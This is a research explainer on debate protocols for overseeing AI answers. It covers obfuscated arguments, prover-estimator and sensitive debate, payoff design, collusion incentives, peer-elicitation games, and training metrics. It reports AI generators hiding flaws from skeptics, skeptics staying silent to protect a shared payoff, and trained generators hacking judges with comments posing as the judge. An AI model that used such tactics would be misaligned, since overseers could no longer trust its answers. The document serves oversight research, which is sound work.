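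Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, since the honest side could explain that finding factors is much harder than proving the test correct. Arguments in physics are harder to defend this way. An expert may distrust an argument because similar approaches have gone wrong before, and a layperson can't check that. Honest arguments also became long. Two of them already had around 30 parts when less than half of each argument had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to rule for the honest side.

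This is good evidence that people can construct such arguments, but weak evidence about how often they succeed. Barnes and Christiano gave no success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### One false line in a thousand

Formal logic gives a recipe for hiding a flaw. Suppose the generator wants to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and is hard to check, and argues:

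1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The two lines together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false (line 1 if A is false, line 2 if A is true). The generator then defends each line L with a new statement B and two new lines, "if B, then L" and "if that conditional is true, then L is true". When L is true, both new lines are true. When L is false, exactly one of them is false (the first if B is true, the second if B is false). That gives four lines, exactly one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 lines, and still only one is false.

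A skeptic that can challenge one line at random finds the false one with probability 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. It would have to challenge 512 different lines to have an even chance. If the generator gains 1 when its claim survives and loses 3 when it doesn't, it earns 1 − 4/1,024 = 0.996 on average by lying. It earns 1 from a true claim that always survives, so lying is more profitable if the work of being honest reduces that payoff by more than 0.004.

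Unlike the bad step of an evasive prover in SPRIG, the false line stays just as puzzling after the generator expands it.

Examining only one path through an argument saves work only if the skeptic knows where the flaw is. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and each expands into a hundred smaller ones that a person can judge. If the skeptic knows which step is wrong, the generator needs to write out only 200 steps instead of 10,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that if neither player knows, the skeptic has to check every step. It suggests having the skeptic test the generator on related problems built around an answer only the skeptic knows. For example, the skeptic could multiply two primes and ask which range contains a factor of the result. If the generator can't answer, it has no good basis for claiming that a range contains no factors of RSA-2048.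 This method works for only some kinds of problem.

### Estimates in place of challenges

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removes the need for the skeptic to find the flaw. The generator is called the prover and the skeptic the estimator. A game with d levels goes as follows:

1. The generator answers yes or no to the question, and the skeptic gives a probability that the right answer is yes.
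2. The generator says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into sub-claims, with a rule for combining their answers.
3. The skeptic gives a probability for each sub-claim, which may depend on the answers to earlier ones.
4. A program works out what these estimates imply for the claim and compares the result with the skeptic's earlier estimate.
5. The generator picks a sub-claim and says in which direction the skeptic's estimate is wrong. The game then repeats from step 2 with that sub-claim.
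6. After d levels of splitting, a human judge rules on the last sub-claim.

The payoffs depend on a number ρ, which measures how sensitive a claim is to errors about its sub-claims. Let p be the skeptic's estimate for the current claim, and let s be +1 if the generator calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the current version of the protocol, the generator's average payoffs are:

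| Stage | Generator receives |
|---|---|
| Opening | ρ^−(d+1) × the probability the skeptic gave to the generator's answer |
| Level k, from d down to 1 | ρ^−k × s × (probability implied by the sub-claims − p) |
| Final ruling | s × (1 − p) if the sub-claim is true, s × (0 − p) if it is false |

The skeptic receives the negative of each amount, so the game is zero-sum. Later payoffs are larger, so a player can't make up for a bad ending with early gains.

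#### One round with a true claim

Suppose the claim is that a drug lowers blood pressure, and the players agree to count it as true if at least six of ten trials support it. All ten do. Five trials would have to fail together to overturn the result, so ρ is 10/5 = 2. With one level of splitting, the opening is worth up to 1/4 and the comparison up to 1/2.

The generator answers yes. An honest skeptic gives 100% to the claim and to each trial, and the generator earns 0.25. A dishonest skeptic might say 20% instead. It then has to choose between keeping its story consistent and returning to the truth:

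| Skeptic's estimates | Opening | Comparison | Final ruling | Generator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 100%, each trial 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Claim 20%, each trial 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Claim 20%, each trial 100% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |

In the second row, the skeptic supposes an 80% chance that five randomly chosen trials all fail. This implies 20% for the claim and 60% for each trial. The generator says that 60% is too low for one of the trials, the judge agrees, and the generator gains 0.4. In the third row, the skeptic avoids this loss but contradicts its first estimate. With either lie, the skeptic loses 0.2 more than it would by being honest.

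#### One round with a hidden flaw

Now suppose the claim is false, and the skeptic knows this from other evidence. The generator supports the claim with ten sub-claims that must all hold. One is false, but neither player knows which. The skeptic gives the claim a probability of 0% and, assuming exactly one sub-claim fails, gives each sub-claim 90%.

The generator has to pick a sub-claim and a direction. If it says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of 0. Saying "too high" also averages 0. So the generator earns nothing from the lie on average, even though the skeptic never found the flaw. A skeptic with one random challenge would have found the flaw only 10% of the time.

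This depends on the generator not knowing where the flaw is. If it planted the flaw, it can pick the false sub-claim, say 90% is too high and gain 0.9, more than the 0.25 it earns by telling the truth. The game would then reward it for planting errors that the skeptic can't find. In a discussion under the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving said the theory assumes players with the same knowledge. A generator shouldn't be able to hide much from a similar model that can read its reasoning or its context, but a stronger or very different generator might.

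### What the theorems guarantee

An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' estimates change the main claim's probability by at most ρε. In the drug example, errors of 0.4 changed that probability by 0.8.

**Completeness.** If the generator can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable at every level, it can guarantee itself an average payoff of at least

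1/ρ^(d+1)

against any skeptic, however much computation the skeptic uses. If the skeptic's first estimate is off by ε, it saves ε/ρ^(d+1) at the opening. To stay consistent, it must then misjudge some sub-claim by at least ε/ρ, where each unit of error costs ρ times as much. Whether it keeps lying or returns to the truth, it ends up losing at least ε/ρ^d.

**Soundness.** For every strategy of the generator, there is a skeptic that holds the generator's average payoff to at most

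(share of questions answered correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The error term η can be made smaller by giving the skeptic more computation. This result doesn't need stability.

Together they limit the generator's error rate at equilibrium. Suppose the generator commits to a strategy first and the skeptic then plays close to its best response. If honest arguments meet each of the two completeness conditions on all but a share ε of questions, and η and the players' errors are small enough, the generator answers a share of less than 5ε incorrectly. With ε at 1%, it answers more than 95% of questions correctly. The wrong answers could still all concern the same topic, because the guarantee covers only the average.

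The soundness proof shows that a good skeptic exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. It builds the skeptic by repeatedly looking for a pattern that lets the generator tell the skeptic's estimates from the true answers, then correcting the estimates. Each correction needs the true answers, which nobody has. The hope is that ordinary training will find a skeptic about as good.

This skeptic also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims, because it has to represent a probability for every combination of answers. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. The payoff for truth is small in deep debates. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guarantee is 1/4,096, while a single final ruling can be worth almost 1. Training would need roughly a thousand debates to get a usable signal.

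### Why stability affects usefulness more than safety

Suppose the drug claim requires all ten trials to succeed, and they all do. One failure would now overturn the claim, so ρ is 10, but the designer keeps the payoffs for ρ = 2. A dishonest skeptic can give the claim 0% and each trial 90%, as if one unknown trial had failed. These estimates are consistent, so the truthful generator earns nothing until the final ruling. It then earns 0.1 in total, instead of the promised 0.25. With three levels of this kind, it earns 0.001 instead of 0.0625.

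Without stability, the game may fail to reward true answers, because the skeptic's estimates are the same as they would be if one sub-claim were false. This makes the game less useful, but a false claim still earns about 0 against a good skeptic.

However, a generator that earns almost nothing either way has little incentive to be truthful, so it may well give wrong answers. The safety guarantee helps only if the designer monitors the average payoff and refuses to use a generator whose payoff is below the threshold. In the drug example, a payoff near 0.25 would be a good sign, but one near 0.1 would not.

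One way to make an argument stable is to support each step with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If nine pieces are each misleading 10% of the time, the majority is misleading about 0.09% of the time when they are independent, but 10% of the time when they all share the same error. For example, nine trials that used the same faulty monitor could all have reported a fall in blood pressure, and a judge who checked any one report would find the fall recorded there.

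Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes admired the theory but did not think the protocol solved the examples from the original post on obfuscated arguments. The 2025 definition of stability required errors to shrink from the sub-claims to the main claim, which ruled out any argument that needs every step to be right. The current definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ, but this helps such arguments little. If an argument needs all q of its sub-claims, ρ equals q, and training needs about as many debates as if the skeptic challenged sub-claims at random.

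It is unclear how often this matters. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. She also finds it plausible that the general recipe for obfuscated arguments fails under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Irving said later debate experiments had been too small in various ways to detect the problem.

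### Random challenges to stable arguments

If an argument is stable, a false conclusion requires many false sub-claims, so the skeptic can find one by chance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a simpler protocol on this idea. The generator splits its claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. The skeptic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to those answers, and the generator loses immediately if the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise, the skeptic picks a sub-claim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more to the conclusion, and the game continues with that one until the judge rules after d levels.

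Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and the generator says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so a random pick among the 66 finds one about a quarter of the time. If the generator says that only 50 papers support the claim, the claim is false if even one of them doesn't, and a random pick may find that paper only 2% of the time. The limit on ρ stops the generator from making the second kind of argument.

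A false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each run. With a limit of ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that is one run in 64, so about 290 runs catch a false answer 99% of the time. Examining every branch would take 99³, or about 970,000, rulings. If the designer uses only one run per question, it may refute as few as 1.6% of false claims, and the generator's gain and loss must add up to more than 64 times the cost of honest work.

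Honest play is a dominant strategy for both players, which is a stronger result than an equilibrium where the generator moves first. It also holds for each question, not just on average. But Li and colleagues assume that the judge never makes mistakes, and they leave out the effort honest work takes.

They also prove that no other protocol can do much better if the only way to learn about the final sub-claims is to ask the judge. Suppose the best way to split a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels. A checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 0.8ρ^d rulings, even if it can see the whole argument and the skeptic is honest. With three levels, where each claim splits into 99 sub-claims that must all hold, that is about 776,000 rulings. Li and colleagues leave open the possibility that a skeptic with its own knowledge of where errors tend to occur could do better.

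The protocols therefore work better for arguments that rest on many pieces of evidence than for proofs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests having a proof checker handle the mathematical sub-claims and the estimator handle the rest.

### A first attempt to train the players

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate, using questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both players started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and then trained separately. The adjudicator, a stronger model (either gpt-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0), checked the last sub-claim several times and took a majority vote.

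Guan and Hou trained the skeptic to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). They trained the generator with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They updated the skeptic in every iteration and the generator in every fifth, which fits the theory, in which the skeptic should adapt before each change to the generator.

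Neither player learned much:

| Measure | Result with the 1-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|
| Skeptic's Brier score | Fewer extreme spikes than without training, but no steady improvement |
| Skeptic's accuracy | Around 0.6 throughout |
| Generator's average reward | Mostly negative, with a few brief positive spikes |
| Generator's distance from the original model | Almost flat |

Larger models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, did no better. Their Brier scores still fluctuated heavily, and the generator's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the generator's sub-claims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the skeptic gave estimates near 50% at every level.

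Guan and Hou describe these outcomes as degenerate strategies that exploit the skeptic's weaknesses or settle into uninformative play. The sample debate fits the description of uninformative play, but the measurements don't fit exploitation, because a generator that had learned to exploit the skeptic should have moved away from the original model and earned more. Guan and Hou themselves say that a frozen generator would probably have behaved much the same.

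They conclude that the failure is structural and not caused by scale or their implementation. In their view, the payoffs may favour truth in equilibrium, but ordinary training can't find that equilibrium. The experiment can't establish this, because the generator barely trained, receiving at most 20 updates in 100 iterations. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, and even that model is tiny compared with the systems the protocol is meant for.

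The theory also doesn't guarantee success with players this weak. Completeness requires a generator that can answer every sub-claim correctly. If neither model can follow a long passage, estimates near 50% may be the best the skeptic can do, and a generator that can't tell where those estimates are wrong should earn about zero. Given the theorems, the poor results should be expected. Guan and Hou's limitations section lists the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that scale isn't the problem.

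Their version also differs from the protocol in ways that affect the payoffs. The skeptic minimises its own prediction error instead of receiving the negative of the generator's reward, so the game is not zero-sum. In the steps they describe, the generator doesn't have to say whether an estimate is too high or too low, and there are none of the payments for inconsistent estimates that the completeness proof relies on. They also treat the repeated checks of the last sub-claim as a substitute for stability. Repeated checks reduce random errors in the ruling, but stability depends on how the main claim follows from its sub-claims.

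The labels may also have been a problem. Guan and Hou write that the ruling on the last sub-claim supplies the labels for the claims above it. But a false claim can have many true sub-claims, especially if the sub-claims have drifted off the subject, so this rule could have trained the skeptic to accept false claims.

The measurements don't test obfuscation either. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow, built no arguments with hidden flaws and didn't measure whether the generator hid any. They describe two comparison methods, direct answers and ordinary recursive debate, but give no results for them. They also don't report how many questions the trained system answered correctly. The skeptic's accuracy of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the sub-claims were true, because if 60% were, always answering "true" would have scored the same.

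In a structural failure, by contrast, the generator's reward would rise during training while its answers became less accurate, or the generator would not learn to tell the truth even though it could answer the sub-claims and faced a well-calibrated skeptic. Guan and Hou sensibly propose first making the rulings reliable on claims that a program can check, then training the skeptic on a fixed set of sub-claims, and only then training both players together. They would test hidden flaws last, once training is stable.

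## Deciding whether to keep the game zero-sum

Guan and Hou rewarded their skeptic for accurate predictions instead of for beating the generator, so the two players no longer had opposite payoffs. Designers can have good reasons for such a change, such as wanting a skeptic that admits when a claim is right or players that avoid confusing the judge. But Kovařík argued in the 2020 post *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that such changes will very likely break debate as a way of checking an AI's answers. Any reward or penalty that the players share gives them a reason to spare each other.

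### How a shared penalty protects a flaw

In Kovařík's example, a player notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out improves the player's chance of winning but may confuse the judge. Suppose a skeptic faces these chances:

| | Skeptic wins | Skeptic loses | Judge confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Points out the flaw | 48% | 42% | 10% |

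A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. If confusion counts as a draw worth 0, speaking earns 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06 on average and silence earns 0, so the skeptic speaks. If both players lose 1 when the judge is confused, speaking earns 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the skeptic does better by staying silent about a fatal flaw. Any shared penalty above 0.6 makes silence the better choice.

Shared bonuses can do the same. Suppose confusion is again a draw, but both players receive a bonus whenever the generator's claim survives. Speaking lowers the chance of survival from 50% to 42%, so silence is the better choice when the bonus exceeds 0.75.

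The players don't have to agree on anything for this to happen, because the skeptic does best by staying silent anyway. Kovařík suggests imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and being wary of any change that would create a conflict of interest. A designer can also check that the two players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, since the players can gain by colluding if they don't. A rule that destroys part of a lost stake fails this test.

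### Deals between opponents

Players with opposite payoffs can still both expect to gain from a deal if their beliefs differ, as one commenter on Kovařík's post pointed out. The minimax guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the players agree on the odds. Suppose the generator thinks a laboratory test has an 80% chance of coming out positive, and the skeptic thinks 20%. If they persuade the judge to settle the round by that test, with a positive result counting for the generator, each expects an 80% chance of winning. Both may prefer this to arguing about the claim, even if the test has nothing to do with the claim.

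Kovařík replied that he had assumed the players were copies of each other, which would remove most such disagreements. This is a good reason to use one model for both roles, as Kenton and colleagues did.

The same commenter raised the harder problem that training may not give the players the goals the designer wrote down. Suppose a person declares the winner by pressing a button. One player might learn the goal of having a finger on the button, and the other might learn the goal of having no current flow through it. These goals conflict in every training round, but both are met if somebody unplugs the button and then presses it.

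Kovařík answered that any capable AI might learn the wrong goal, with or without a debate, and that a designer who relies on the opponent to prevent this has already made a mistake. That seems right, but it limits the case for strict opposition, because zero-sum payoffs make the players opponents only if they care about those payoffs.

### Paying a skeptic to concede

The main drawback of strict opposition is that the skeptic has no reason to admit that a claim is right. If it loses 1 point whether it concedes or raises an objection that fails, even an objection with a tiny chance of success is better than conceding. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, this incentive led the skeptic to disregard a prompt telling it to confirm correct solutions. They also allowed draws in preliminary runs, but these did no better than training without a skeptic. This result is only weak evidence about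 rewards for conceding, since a draw that splits the reward equally still leaves the players opposed.

A challenge fee can lead the skeptic to concede while keeping the game zero-sum, as long as the generator receives the fee. Suppose the skeptic gains 1 for a successful objection, loses 1 for a concession, and loses 1 + F for a failed objection, where F is the fee. Compared with conceding, a successful objection leaves the skeptic 2 better off, and a failed one leaves it F worse off. If the adjudicator upholds 10% of baseless objections, a fee of 0.25 is enough to make conceding to a true claim the better choice. The skeptic would still raise any objection with more than an 11% chance of success.

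Demski proposed a different solution in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The generator opens with a proposal, and the players take turns replying. After each reply, the judge decides whether it defeats the previous statement, assuming that nobody will answer the reply. A successful reply earns 1 point, and the player whose statement it defeated loses 2. Conceding or replying unconvincingly earns 0. The debate can end at random after any turn.

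In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with $100. One AI suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the next apartment might not allow pets, which takes the scores to −2 and +1. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten, and the second concedes, which leaves both on −1.

#### The honest equilibrium

Suppose every false statement has a convincing refutation, and both players make only honest statements and concede when they have none to make. If a player answers a true statement with a convincing lie, it gains 1 and then loses 2 unless the debate ends first. If the debate ends with probability p after each turn, the lie earns

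1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative whenever p is below one half. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. If a defeated player lost only 1 point, the lie would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p, so lying would always be slightly better than conceding. This is why Demski made the loss larger than the gain. Points also accumulate, so a player that has already lied has no reason to keep lying.

#### The other equilibria

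The game has other equilibria if true statements can also be refuted with convincing lies. Suppose the generator lies and the skeptic can raise a true objection, which the generator would refute with another lie with probability d. Objecting earns the skeptic 1 − 2d on average. If d is above one half, the skeptic does better by conceding, so the generator can lie without losing anything.

This looks like the honest equilibrium from the outside, because in both the generator makes a proposal, the skeptic concedes at once and both players score 0. A designer therefore can't tell by counting concessions which equilibrium the players have reached. Early concessions also give the players little practice at refuting dishonest objections.

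The objection about collusion applies here too. Every successful reply lowers the players' combined score by one point, so that score is highest if neither objects to anything. Demski compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by harming the other but both are better off if neither does. One answer is that this worry treats models in training too much like people. If training rewards each reply only for its immediate effect on the score, it should teach the players to take the point rather than cooperate. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about collusion, but it doesn't help when d is above one half and training takes the next reply into account, because conceding is then the skeptic's own best choice.

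#### What Demski withdrew

Demski originally argued that zero-sum scoring would encourage a losing player to keep inventing replies, hoping to have the last word. Rohin Shah replied that if every statement, true or false, has a convincing answer, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. If some true statements have no convincing answer and debates are long enough to reach them, honesty also wins under zero-sum scoring.

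Demski then added a note conceding that the post gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum payoffs. Demski still hoped for a weaker assumption, that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find during training than honest refutations.

Zero-sum scoring can also give players the incentive that Demski wanted. Suppose the first successful reply moves 1 point from one player to the other, the next moves 2, the next 4, and so on. A lie that gains 2 points then risks losing 4, the same ratio as in Demski's rule, but the players' combined score doesn't change. However, the last few replies decide almost the entire outcome, so a late mistake by the judge is very damaging.

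Demski's proposal still has one advantage. If researchers had a tool that detected lying inside a model, they could penalise lies by either player, because both are supposed to be honest. In a zero-sum game where the skeptic must attack true claims, the same penalty would punish the skeptic for doing what the game requires.

### Rewarding information directly

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue for giving up opposition altogether. They prove that competitive debate has an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the players' messages, so competition alone doesn't guarantee any improvement. They propose instead rewarding each player for how much its message reduces uncertainty about the true answer.

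The proof treats debate as cheap talk, where players can send any message, true or false, without penalty. This amounts to assuming that the judge can't refute false claims more often than true ones, and no payoffs favour truth under that assumption. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets the worst equilibrium of the competitive game against the best equilibrium of the collaborative one. Nobody can pay the proposed reward without already knowing the true answer.

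Their experiments used prompts instead of rewards. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B looked for errors in answers by GPT-4, and the researchers scored them on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives extra weight to finding every error. The pair averaged 83.5 when told to collaborate, 82.1 when told to seek consensus and 62.1 when told to compete for assigned sides. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. Competition lowered the score considerably, but collaboration was only slightly better than a single model. The experiments don't show what the models would learn if they were trained with such payoffs as rewards.

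### Skeptics that are free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a skeptic that was free to agree with the generator. The generator solved a problem, the skeptic said whether it thought the solution was right, and both then made further speeches. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the generator defended its solution without a skeptic. It also tested shorter versions without the later speeches, in which the judge saw either the solution and the skeptic's opening speech or only the solution.

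In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, as well as more than 700 maths problems. They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance at recognising correct solutions and at recognising incorrect ones. If 60.8% of the solutions in a set were correct, a judge that approved every solution would be 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378.

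| Task | Players / judge | Full debate | Solution and skeptic's opening | Consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
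| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in five of the eight cases. It made no clear difference for gpt-oss on code or for the smaller Qwen pair on either task. Consultancy is a poor baseline on maths, because hearing the generator defend itself made every judge do worse than seeing the solution alone. Debate beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pair on maths, but the judge did no better after a debate than with the solution alone, which leaves four cases where debate clearly beat both baselines.

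The gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain over consultancy on code fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

#### The capability floor

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the skeptic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge is capable enough to check the skeptic's reasoning. Weaker judges tended to summarise that reasoning rather than check it, and made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check it. On code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when no skeptic took part, but in only 16–31% when one did.

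Both conditions failed together in the unsuccessful pairs on code, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The floor also depends on the task.

The stronger judges may not have been as careful as their checking rates suggest. When a skeptic was present on code problems, the judge in the larger Qwen pair did its own checking in at least 97% of its correct verdicts. But its recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, fell from 0.875 when the skeptic was right to 0.466 when the skeptic was wrong. Harder problems probably explain some of this drop, since those are the ones skeptics get wrong. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judges mostly rubber-stamped the skeptic's view, which works well when the skeptic is honest but would be dangerous if it were trained to win.

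#### Rebuttals and rewards

The later speeches added no measurable benefit. In the pairs where debate helped on code and puzzles, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them 94–99% of the time. For labelling answers, a single critique is therefore about as good and takes less compute.

However, freedom to choose a position doesn't guarantee an improvement. When Elasky and Nakasako let both participants choose in an earlier experiment, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong.

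All of these experiments test debate at the time of use, without training the players on the judge's verdicts, so the skeptic had nothing to gain by agreeing or disagreeing. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments said the design sounded like a "scaffolded grader" (a grading model with extra structure around it) rather than adversarial debate. That seems fair. The results don't show whether a skeptic would stay honest if its payoff rewarded concessions.

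Elasky and colleagues plan to train players with such a payoff. When the players disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gets anything, unless they are both wrong, in which case both lose. Suppose each gain or loss is 1 and the judge decides who is wrong. A skeptic that agrees with a false claim loses 1 only if the judge rejects the claim anyway, which happens with probability j. If it objects instead, the judge upholds the objection with probability s. Objecting is better when

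2s − 1 > −j, so s > (1 − j)/2.

Under the planned rule, if the judge has a 10% chance of noticing the flaw unaided, the skeptic stays quiet unless its objection has at least a 45% chance of success. In the zero-sum game with a fee of 0.25, it would object if the chance were above 11%. The planned rule protects true claims better, because baseless objections are worthwhile only if the judge upholds more than half of them. But it would leave many hard-to-explain flaws unreported, as Kovařík feared. The generator also earns 0 from any claim that the skeptic and the judge accept, whether it is true or false.

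### Paying evaluators for agreement

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the skeptic with several evaluators, called discriminators. A generator answers questions, and each discriminator independently labels every answer correct or incorrect. The discriminators earn rewards for agreeing with each other, and the generator aims to match their majority vote, so nobody needs to know the right answers.

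If discriminators were paid simply for agreeing, they could all earn the reward by saying "correct" every time, so the payment uses a more careful measure. Suppose two discriminators label eight answers, split into two groups of four. Within each group, let a be the number of answers both call correct, d the number both call incorrect, b the number only the first calls correct, and c the number only the second calls correct. The payment is the product of the two groups' values of ad − bc.

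| Reports in each group | ad − bc | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| They agree that two answers are correct and two are incorrect | 4 | 16 |
| One says "correct" every time | 0 | 0 |
| One reverses its label every time, after which they always disagree | −4 | 16 |

With at least two discriminators and four tasks, a discriminator maximises its expected payment by reporting its own judgment, whatever the others do. This is not the only optimal strategy, because reversing every label earns the same expected payment, as the last row shows. The guarantee also covers only whether discriminators report what they believe, and those beliefs may be false.

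The proof assumes that the tasks are similar and that each discriminator uses the same strategy for all of them. It also assumes that the discriminators' judgments are independent once the true answer is fixed, so one discriminator's mistakes don't make another's more likely. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify the independence assumption by saying the models process each answer separately. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistake without communicating.

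Suppose half of the answers are correct and two discriminators each judge them with 80% accuracy, making independent mistakes. If they report honestly, ad − bc, calculated with probabilities, is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09. Now suppose half of the answers have a confident tone, whether or not they are correct, and both discriminators label exactly those answers correct. The figure rises to 0.5² = 0.25. Expected payment grows with the square of this figure, so judging by tone pays nearly eight times as much as judging by truth. A discriminator that exposes the mistake is paid less because it departs from the shared view.

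In the experiments, three discriminators, each with about 7 billion parameters, adjusted their labels over ten iterations without any change to the underlying models. Their majority vote reached 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best competing method. But the best single discriminator had already scored 82.9%, about 4 points lower than the vote. On GPQA, a harder four-option test, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 22.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

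### Choosing payoffs for a purpose

A zero-sum game is the best default for training a generator on questions whose answers nobody can check. There, a flaw that is hard to explain may come to light only if the skeptic has a strong reason to point it out. A designer who also wants concessions should first try a fee paid to the generator, which keeps the game zero-sum.

A skeptic that is free to agree is a sensible choice when already trained models are used to label answers. The designer should first use problems with known solutions to check that the skeptic is more accurate than the judge, and that the judge rejects the skeptic's bad objections. If the labels will later serve as training rewards for the skeptic, the designer has to check again during training that the judge rejects bad objections.

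Payments for agreement suit large batches of similar items and evaluators that make different mistakes. A labelled sample can test whether the evaluators' mistakes differ. Two independent evaluators with 20% error rates should both be wrong on about 4% of items, so a much higher figure is a reason not to pay them for agreement.

Shared penalties for confusion may be useful when the goal is to help people reason about a question. Kovařík allows for this use but warns designers not to treat such penalties as a safety check on an AI's answers.

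## Training the players and testing whether winning tracks truth

Payoffs only define what counts as winning. The designer has to train the players on questions with known answers to find out what they learn. The designer should use those answers for scoring but keep them out of the rewards, because the game is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

### What to measure

Proposal accuracy, A, is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, and the win rate, W, is the share that survive. The adjudicator makes two kinds of error. Wrongful refutations, t, are the share of correct answers that it rules refuted, and wrongful acceptances, 1 − f, are the share of wrong answers that survive. The win rate follows from the other three figures:

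W = A(1 − t) + (1 − A)(1 − f).

These invented runs all start from the first row:

| What the players learn | Proposal accuracy | Wrongful refutations | Wrongful acceptances | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 10% | 30% | 66% |
| Generator solves more problems | 80% | 10% | 30% | 78% |
| Generator hides its errors better | 60% | 10% | 60% | 78% |
| Generator persuades instead of solving | 40% | 10% | 70% | 78% |
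| Generator solves more, skeptic bluffs more | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |

The win rate can therefore rise from 66% to 78% whether the quality of the answers improves, stays the same or declines. In the last row, the win rate falls even though the answers have improved.

The bad cases happen in practice. When Kenton and colleagues trained a generator without a skeptic, the judge voted for it more and more often, while the generator's accuracy peaked early and then fell. The generator had learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or as its critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained models against untuned model judges on school maths problems and found the judges easy to exploit. The successful hacks were ordinary wrong solutions, so reading a few transcripts for strange text would not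 have revealed them.

Training the generator harder raises its win rate almost by definition. Proposal accuracy also rises as long as solving the problem is the easiest way to win. Once fooling the adjudicator is easier, wrongful acceptances rise instead. Training the skeptic harder lowers the generator's win rate, either because the skeptic finds more real flaws or because it gets more correct answers refuted. When both players train, these effects can cancel out, so a flat win rate doesn't show that learning has stopped.

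Kenton and colleagues checked for hidden learning by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Later generators won more often against the same skeptic until about 40% of the way through training, and later skeptics did better against the same generator for roughly the first 25%.

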